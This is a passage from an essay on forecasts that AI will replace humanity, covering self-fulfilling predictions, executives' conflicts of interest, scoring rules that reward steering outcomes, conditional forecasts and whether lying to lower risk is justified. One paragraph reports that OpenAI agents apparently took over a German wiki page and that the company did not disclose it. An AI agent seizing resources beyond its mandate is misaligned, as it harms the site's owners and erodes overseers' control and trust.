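Biggs gives the example of Charles Ponzi, who in 1920 offered investors in Boston a 50% profit in 45 days, supposedly from trading postal coupons. Ponzi never attempted the trade. He paid early investors with money from later ones, so the promised profits were real for people who cashed in. The sums invested quadrupled every month until the authorities began to investigate. Biggs counts such deliberate fictions as self-fulfilling prophecies, provided that only the person who started them knew the truth. Investors' belief allowed Ponzi to keep his promise for several months, but it could never have made the coupon trade profitable. By contrast, an AI company that raises money with a vision of superintelligence spends it on trying to build superintelligence, and may succeed or fail for technical reasons.

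### "It is inevitable, so help it along"

Sutton calls replacement inevitable and encourages people to welcome it, much as Marxists call the revolution inevitable and urge people to start it. Biggs thinks this combination seems contradictory but motivates people very well.

The contradiction is easy to see in terms of probability. Helping to bring about replacement makes sense, for someone who wants it, only if

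P(R | help) > P(R | do not help)

If replacement is inevitable, its probability is close to 1 whether or not a particular programmer works toward it. Even if she welcomes replacement, she then has no reason to work on it. If her work raises the chance from 60% to 61%, she has a reason to do it, but replacement is not inevitable. Trying to recruit her by claiming that replacement is inevitable is therefore inconsistent, because the claim implies that her help isn't needed.

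Someone who expects AI to take over may have other reasons to join in. Even if she can't affect whether it happens, she might buy shares in an AI company or take a well-paid job there to profit from it. Biggs says that people act on free-market economics partly because they expect to profit from doing so. The prospect of profit gives her a reason to benefit from replacement while it lasts, but not to want it or make it more likely.

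A more serious reply is that people can affect when or how an inevitable event happens. Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". A supporter of replacement might likewise say that AI will take over no matter what we do, but that good people can make it happen sooner or more gently.

This reply is consistent, but it gives her opponents an equally good reason to act. If supporters can bring replacement forward by five years, opponents may be able to delay it by five, and then delay it again. A forecaster who still calls replacement inevitable has to explain why the delays must end. Hastening replacement may also conflict with making it gentler, since people in a hurry have less time to take care. Someone who thinks we can influence only how replacement happens could therefore have a good reason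 to slow down.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marxists in a different way. On his account, the revolution was inevitable because workers would have good reasons to fight for it, not because it would happen whatever they did. A forecaster could similarly say that humanity's replacement by AI is inevitable because people will see that it is good and choose it. But this only predicts what people will choose, and anyone who hears it can still ask whether replacement is good. If it isn't, the fact that others will choose it is no reason to choose it too.

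### Who gains from being believed

The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026), responding to a week of alarming news in September 2026, argues in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* that technology executives' predictions are often "power plays in disguise". She gives the example of the prediction that AI has a more than 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030, and writes that an executive who says such things is selling a product. She thinks most predictions contain "veiled orders", as when an executive frightens people into giving him more power because he promises to control what he is building.

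Véliz would ask who is making the prediction, whether their unusual social circle has distorted their judgement, whether they have a conflict of interest, and who would benefit if people believed them. She would also ask what data the prediction comes from, or whether someone made the number up. She does not want companies to choose the questions. In her view, people should ask what the AI race is for before they ask whether they will win it.

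Even when forecasters are sincere, the most prominent ones may owe their position partly to their confidence. Biggs gives the example of homeopaths whose remedies have no physical effect. The most enthusiastic ones persuade their patients best, so the patients feel better and those practices thrive, although nobody has lied. Similarly, a founder who is certain that superintelligence is near may find it easier to attract money and staff than one who has doubts. The heads of the largest AI companies could then be unusually confident even if the evidence were evenly balanced.

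But the people who build AI also know the most about it. Nobody outside OpenAI could have measured how often its agents needed help, or where its computing power went after the August restrictions. If the public ignored everything AI companies said, it would miss this information. Companies choose what to publish, though. Fortune reported that, shortly before OpenAI released its figures, evidence emerged that its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed this.

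Some warnings also go against the interests of those who give them. OpenAI admits that it does not know how to safely let AI take over its own improvement, which is one of the company's main goals. Amodei's September essay asked for limits on the pace of his own industry. Véliz could reply that frightening statements advertise a company's power, and that limits might protect the leading companies from newcomers. So it helps to consider how a particular statement could hurt the company that makes it. Saying that AI may be powerful enough to end the world could attract investors, but admitting that a restriction on one model mostly moved the work to other models does not, and it gives governments a reason to regulate the company's total computing power.

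A motive to say something does not make it false. An umbrella seller who predicts rain may be right, but if he predicts it every day, you learn nothing from his forecast and have to look at the sky instead. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and an executive would warn of it 80% of the time whether or not it is. His warning should leave your estimate at 50%. If there is a 60% chance that he would make some admission against his own interest when the danger is real, and only a 20% chance when it is not, hearing that admission should raise your estimate to 75%. Neither statement should make you think the danger is less likely, so it is a mistake to treat a conflict of interest as a refutation.

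Véliz also writes that predictions become self-fulfilling only if people believe them and act accordingly. This leaves out models and plans that affect people who have never heard of them. Her advice protects readers if it stops them from obeying an executive who only wants their money, but it makes them less safe if the danger is real and they dismiss it as a sales pitch.

### Questions for the forecaster

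A listener who hears the head of an AI company forecast replacement could ask:

- Why do you think so? Trends and test results are evidence that it will happen. Cures for diseases and victory over a rival are reasons for building AI, and do not show that anyone will succeed.
- What have you assumed that your own company will do, and what would your forecast be if it stopped?
- What would make you stop, and who else has the power to stop you?
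- What would count as being wrong, and by what date? Have you changed the wording since you first said it?
- Which of your figures can an independent evaluator check, and what have you left out?
- Would you have told us this if it were false?
- What do you want us to do about it, and if you are right, would our doing it make any difference?

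## What honest forecasting requires

Some people who forecast replacement own no AI shares and have no say in what any laboratory does. They still have to decide what to publish, and publishing it may change the odds of replacement.

In the earlier example, the public becomes discouraged when it hears a high number, and its response is f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p. Suppose nobody has published a forecast yet and people assume that replacement cannot happen, so the real chance is 10%. A forecaster could publish nothing, publish the fixed point (the number that stays correct once announced), publish conditional forecasts, or publish whichever number would have the best effects.

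| What the forecaster publishes | Chance of replacement afterwards | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, keeping a private forecast of 10% | 10% | Yes, but nobody hears it |
| The fixed point, 25% | 25% | Yes |
| "10% if nobody gives up, 70% if everybody does" | 10% to 70%, depending on what people do | Yes |
| The number with the best effects, 0% | 10% | No |

The private forecast is a useful record of what the forecaster thought, but it helps nobody prevent replacement, and it stays correct only while it stays secret. Silence also looks better here than it usually would, because these people happen to start with the most helpful belief. If they already put the chance at 50%, the real chance would be 40%, and silence would leave it there.

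A government that has to plan for replacement can rely on the 25% forecast. But publishing the forecast raises the probability of replacement by 15 percentage points, and readers cannot tell from the number that their own discouragement causes the increase.

If a published forecast of p leads a share p of the public to give up trying to prevent replacement, the probability of replacement might become f(p) = 10% × (1 − p) + 70% × p. A conditional forecast would tell readers that the probability is 10% if nobody gives up and 70% if everybody does. This shows them how much giving up would raise the risk, but not how many people will give up, so it is less useful to a planner who needs a single number.

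A forecast of 0% would be false, because the chance after announcing it would be 10%. It would do no better than silence for people who have never considered the question. For people who already believe 50%, it would cut the chance from 40% to 10%, so a forecaster might well be tempted to announce it. The most helpful false forecast also depends on how the audience responds. If alarm leads people to take precautions, so that f(p) = 0.7 − 0.6p, the most helpful forecast is 100%. But this runs into Dupuy's difficulty again, because people who thought replacement certain would have no reason to take precautions.

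### Paying forecasters to be accurate

An obvious way to keep forecasters honest is to reward them for being right. The Brier score does this by using a forecast's squared error as a penalty. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe, provided that their reports do not affect the event. That holds for tomorrow's rain. For the public that loses heart, the expected penalty is

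f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p² = 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p²

The penalty is lowest at p = 0, so the best-scoring report is 0%, although the true chance is then 10%.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, explain this kind of result by splitting the penalty into error and variance:

(p − f(p))² + f(p) × (1 − f(p))

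Even a perfect forecaster is penalized for the variance, because nobody can predict a coin toss. A forecast of 25% has zero error and a variance of 0.1875. Forecasting 0% instead raises the error to 0.01 but lowers the variance to 0.09. This is steering in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense, with the forecaster accepting a small error to reduce the variance.

In this example, pursuing a good score makes humanity safer, but a small change reverses this. Suppose that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p, so that replacement has a 30% chance if everyone thinks it impossible and a 90% chance if everyone thinks it certain. The honest forecast is 75%, with an expected penalty of 0.1875. Announcing 100% lowers the expected penalty to 0.10, so a forecaster paid for accuracy would do best by telling people that replacement is certain, even though this raises the chance of replacement to 90%.

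Choosing a different scoring rule does not remove the problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters who have no influence on the outcome expect their best score only when they report their true belief. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for every such rule, there is a possible public response with exactly one fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the probability it brings about, where some other report scores better. If responses vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, setting aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%.

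They also worked out that, with the Brier score and two possible outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true chance is at most the steepness of the response multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. If the steepness is 0.6, as in the examples above, and the best-scoring report is 80%, the true chance could differ from it by up to 18 points. With the alarmed public, f(p) = 0.7 − 0.6p, the best-scoring report is about 45.5% and the true chance is then 42.7%, so the forecaster is nearly honest. Forecasters with little influence, or with forecasts near 50%, have little to gain from misreporting.

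Oesterheld and colleagues also found that better rules are possible if the event has two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit. These rules can bring the best-scoring report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes. But the authors prove that any such rule must make accuracy enormously more valuable at some probabilities than at others, for example by paying an expert millions of dollars near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. If there are several fixed points, the rule also favours either the lowest or the highest. On the S-shaped curve, it would push forecasters towards 5.3% or 94.7%, depending on the designer's choice.

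With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the remaining error arbitrarily small. Forecasts of replacement often have three: humans keep control, humans lose control but survive, or humans die out. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average straight-line distance between the five probabilities in the best-scoring forecast under the Brier score and the five true probabilities was 0.10. The responses were simple and artificial, so this is weak evidence of how large the error would be for a real public. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation and had proposed a simple class of rules that avoids it. Both results were for a narrower model with particular kinds of response.

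Forecasters could instead change how they arrive at the number. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson studied a forecaster who treats the world as given while choosing a forecast, then updates their picture of the world to account for the announcement. Such a forecaster can settle only at a fixed point, because at any other number the true chance differs from the forecast, and a proper score rewards moving the forecast towards the true chance. With the public that loses heart, this leads to 25%, as repeated revision did earlier. Their work concerned AI systems that make predictions, but people could follow the same rule. They would correct the forecast for its effects on the outcome, but never choose it to bring those effects about.

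A prediction market can also settle near a fixed point if each trader has too little weight to move the market's forecast, because none of them then gains much by steering the outcome. A billionaire who trades heavily in a market on AI policy could move the forecast, and so could gain more by steering the outcome.

Scoring forecasts of replacement has a more basic limit, because nobody may be left to score them if they come true. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away to show who forecasts well. They caution that someone can be good at forecasting these milestones and still be bad at predicting AGI.

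### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Even an accurate forecast can hurt the people it concerns. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a medical model can make patients worse off when doctors start to use it and still predict well. Predicting well here means giving higher chances of survival to patients who survive than to those who die.

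In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to cancer patients near the end of life but wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with slow-growing tumours tend to live longer, so the hospital reserves radiotherapy for them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when everyone was treated, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing ones lived for six months. Without treatment, only 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours live that long. The model now separates the two groups better, because the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy helped most.

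The hospital could notice the harm by checking the model's calibration, which is how closely its predicted percentages match the results. The model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% now survive. Poor calibration does not always mean harm, though. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors treat them successfully, its predicted risks will also be too high. If a hospital then withdrew the model for being inaccurate, more patients would have heart attacks. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues studied, if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors use it, either the patients got the same treatment as before or the change in treatment made no difference to them.

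Their setting has one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one. The result may not carry over exactly to more complicated cases, but the general danger does. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a hospital might use a survival model to decide who gets a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. If the machine improves, nobody will find out that it could now save the excluded patients. Similarly, a society that stopped trying to control AI because of a gloomy forecast would never learn whether better methods might have worked.

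Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to some caregivers at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Nobody can run such a trial on forecasts of replacement, but forecasters can avoid treating a good track record as proof that publishing their forecasts does good.

### Conditional forecasts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacement has a 40% chance without international limits on AI and a 10% chance with them. If the forecaster says nothing, there is a 30% chance that governments will agree on limits. The overall chance of replacement is then

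0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%

The forecaster publishes an analysis that raises the chance of limits to 60%. The overall chance falls to

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%

If the analysis gave only the 31% figure, it is now wrong. Separate estimates of 40% without limits and 10% with them would still be valid, and would also show readers how much difference the limits would make.

Climate scientists already forecast this way. Boeken and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives future temperatures for several air pollution scenarios instead of a single prediction. They also show that conditional forecasts can work where no single number would. For example, officials might impose social distancing only if a forecast puts the chance of a large outbreak above one-half. If an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, a forecast above one-half prevents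 the outbreak and a lower one allows it. Any single probability is therefore wrong, but "an outbreak without distancing, none with it" is correct.

This works if two requirements are met. First, publishing the forecast must affect the outcome only by changing whether the stated condition comes about. For example, if AI companies respond to the forecast by rushing to finish their most dangerous systems before any limits arrive, the chance of replacement without limits may no longer be 40%. Second, there must be no other factor that influences both the condition and the outcome, unless the forecaster has allowed for it.

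A case in which limits have no effect shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments trust one another. If they do, they agree on limits, and their trust keeps the chance of replacement at 10% with or without limits. If they don't, they reject limits, and the chance is 40% either way. The forecaster's two figures are then perfectly accurate, since the chance of replacement is 10% when there are limits and 40% when there are none.

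Now the forecast persuades some distrustful governments to sign, so the chance of limits rises to 60%. Half of the cases with limits now involve governments that distrust one another. The chance of replacement with limits therefore rises to 25%, and the overall chance is still 31%. The published figure of 10% was a true conditional probability but a bad guide to what limits would achieve.

Correlation can also make limits on AI look harmful when they help. If governments adopt limits only after a frightening accident, limits will tend to go with high risk even if they reduce it, just as people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home. A forecaster who writes "limits would cut the risk to 10%" is making a claim about cause and effect and needs evidence for it. A forecaster who has only noticed that safer futures tend to include limits should say so.

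Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would shift under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. They argue that officials who know only that an event has a 20% chance learn little about whether a given course of action would change it. They also warn that AI forecasts feed into a system that reacts to expectations. Forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so many of them could make the same mistake, and Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This advice is mainly for American policymakers who use forecasts, and it does not settle what forecasters should do if an honest forecast would make matters worse. Language models did most of the drafting, and human researchers directed and checked it.

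Forecasters can still be tempted to misreport when their forecasts are conditional. Boeken and colleagues imagine a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, which sends everyone to Route B, where traffic is easier to predict, and nobody checks the claim about Route A.

Something similar could happen with limits on AI. Suppose the true chance of replacement is 90% without limits and 50% with them. A forecaster who knows this expects a Brier penalty of 0.09 if governments reject limits and 0.25 if they adopt them, because an even chance is harder to predict. The forecaster can therefore seek a lower penalty by claiming that the chance is 90% either way. If governments believe this, they see no point in limits. The forecast for the path they take is accurate, and no one can test the forecast for the other path. A sincere forecaster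 might make the same claim, so governments have to examine the reasons behind the figure for the option they reject.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. That might suit a company that has one clear aim and can pay its adviser later. But governments disagree about what they want from AI, and someone who forecasts humanity's replacement could not count on being alive to receive the bonus.

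### Should a forecaster lie to save lives?

Suppose the public that loses heart already puts the chance of replacement at 50%, so the real chance is 40%. An honest forecast of 25% would lower the real chance to 25%, but a false forecast of 0% would lower it to 10%. If replacement meant the death of everyone alive, the extra 15-point drop would save more than a billion lives on average. Someone who would lie to a gunman to save one person needs a reason not to give the false forecast.

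The philosopher William James made a related argument in his lecture *The Will to Believe* (1896). He imagined a few bandits robbing a train full of passengers. The passengers could easily overpower them, but each fears that nobody else will join in. If each believed that the whole carriage would rise at once, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob a train. James concluded that evidence cannot always come before belief, because sometimes "faith in a fact can help create the fact". Governments in an assurance game are in much the same position, since each would show restraint if it expected the others to.

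James was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had argued in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Clifford's example was a shipowner who talks himself into believing that his old ship is safe, sends it to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. The shipowner's belief could not make the ship safer. Confidence may not help much with keeping control of AI either if that is mainly an engineering problem, but James has a stronger case if it is mainly a problem of trust between governments.

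James's argument still does not support announcing 0%, because he defended people who believe something, and this forecaster does not believe the announcement. Announcing 0% would not make it true either, since the chance would then be 10%. His reasoning fits the S-shaped curve better. There, 5.3% and 94.7% are both correct if believed, so the forecaster can choose 5.3% because it is safer without saying anything false. But the forecaster should add that the number is low only because people are expected to keep working on the problem.

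Another argument comes from the philosopher of science Richard Rudner, who pointed out in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk.

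If missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, a forecaster should raise the alarm when 9p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability of danger. This is true whenever p is more than 10%, so it can be right to warn people about something that will probably not happen. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists could avoid such judgements by publishing the probability and letting others decide what to do. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that settling on a probability also means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough.

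In 2000, Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to decisions that scientists make throughout their research, such as what to do about unclear slides when examining rat livers for signs of cancer. In her book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but may not take the place of evidence. On this view, a forecaster who puts the chance of replacement at 10% may warn of it because the stakes are high. The forecaster may not announce 0% or 90% to make people behave better, since that would treat a desire for some outcome as evidence.

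A forecaster who cares only about saving lives may not accept that limit. But the practical case for lying is also weak, because forecasters do not know how the public will respond. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the public will lose heart, with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p, or take precautions, with f(p) = 0.7 − 0.6p. The expected chance of replacement is then 40% for every value of p, so a lie does no better than the honest forecast of 40%. If the forecaster gives the discouraging response a 60% chance, the honest forecast is about 38.6% and a false forecast of 0% lowers the risk to 34%. That is a reduction of less than 5 points, compared with 15 if the discouraging response were certain. If precautions were in fact the more likely response, the same lie would raise the risk.

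A public forecast also reaches people who respond to it differently. Announcing a 0% chance of replacement might save campaigners from despair, but it might also persuade legislators that they need no controls. If the forecaster announced 90% instead, that might alarm the legislators but persuade an engineer to start an AI company before someone worse does. The forecaster could give each group a different number, but only until the groups found out. Other forecasters would also take the false number as evidence and adjust their own forecasts.

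Adjusting a forecast to influence its audience can also reduce trust in the forecaster. In December 2020 Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known adviser on Covid-19, told The New York Times that he had been raising his public estimate of the share of people who needed immunity to end the epidemic. He did so partly because of new evidence, but also because polls showed that more Americans would accept a vaccine, and he thought "I can nudge this up a bit". His public estimates stayed within the range he considered plausible, 70% to 90%, but critics could still cite his own statement that he had adjusted a scientific estimate to suit the audience.

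The false forecast in the example reduced the risk only because everyone believed it. Once people suspect that forecasters lower their numbers to keep spirits up, they start to correct for it. If readers think that forecasters routinely take 15 points off the chance of replacement, they will read an honest 10% as 25%. Forecasters who never lied will then have to choose between being misunderstood and lying to compensate. If readers think that a forecaster would say 0% whatever the evidence showed, they will learn nothing from the number and will not believe it even when the danger is small.

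A lie could still be justified in a single emergency, with one known audience, a predictable response and no later forecasts to protect. Forecasts of replacement are different, because many people will go on making them for years to an audience that includes their opponents. A forecaster can also usually say something true that would help. People who lose heart at "25%" may think it is a fact about machines that their own actions cannot change. Telling them that the chance is 10% if they keep trying and 70% if they give up corrects that mistake and gives them a reason to try. Nobody has shown that this would work, but it is much less risky than lying.

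### What forecasters owe their readers

The more influence a forecaster has, the more these duties matter. If a forecast had little influence, for example with a response of f(p) = 0.1 + 0.01p, the correct public forecast would be 10.1%, hardly different from the private forecast of 10%. A blogger with a few hundred readers can usually publish what they believe without worrying about the effect, but the head of an AI company or a government adviser cannot assume the effect will be negligible.

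Forecasters should say exactly what they are predicting, and by when. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey in which experts' median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording the same question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Neither event is the same as humanity's replacement, so a forecaster who uses such dates has to explain how the event would lead to replacement.

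Forecasters should also say what their estimate assumes about people's behaviour. If the estimate would be very different under some policy that governments could adopt, they should give both figures and explain how much of the difference the policy would cause. If nobody has enough evidence to estimate the second figure, they should say so rather than let readers think that no policy would help.

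Forecasters should take care to distinguish "inevitable" from "very likely." Suppose replacement has a 90% chance without a treaty and a 10% chance with one, and governments have only a 1% chance of agreeing on a treaty. The overall chance of replacement is then 89.2%. A forecaster may call replacement very likely, but not inevitable, because a treaty would probably stop it.

Forecasters should explain how publication might change the outcome and whether their estimate already allows for this. They will often be unsure which direction the effect would go, and can say so. They could also write down their private forecast before publishing and leave a dated copy with someone independent. This would stop them from inventing a more flattering prediction if replacement does not happen, though it would not prove that the warning prevented it. If replacement does happen, anyone assessing the forecast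 should check whether it contributed to the outcome before counting it as a success.

Readers also need to know what the forecaster wants, and whether they have any money or power at stake. A forecaster who wants to prevent replacement, using the invented figures for international limits, might write:

> We put the chance that AI will replace humanity by 2060 at 40% if governments do not agree on international limits, and at 10% if they do. We think the limits themselves would account for about two-thirds of the difference. The rest is because governments that can agree on limits are probably better at managing AI anyway. Before publishing this, we thought there was a 30% chance governments would agree. We want to raise that chance, but our forecast could also lead some companies to hurry, and we do not know how large that effect would be.

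This is longer than "replacement is inevitable", and a journalist may print only the 40%. Putting both figures in the same sentence makes it a little harder to leave one out by accident.
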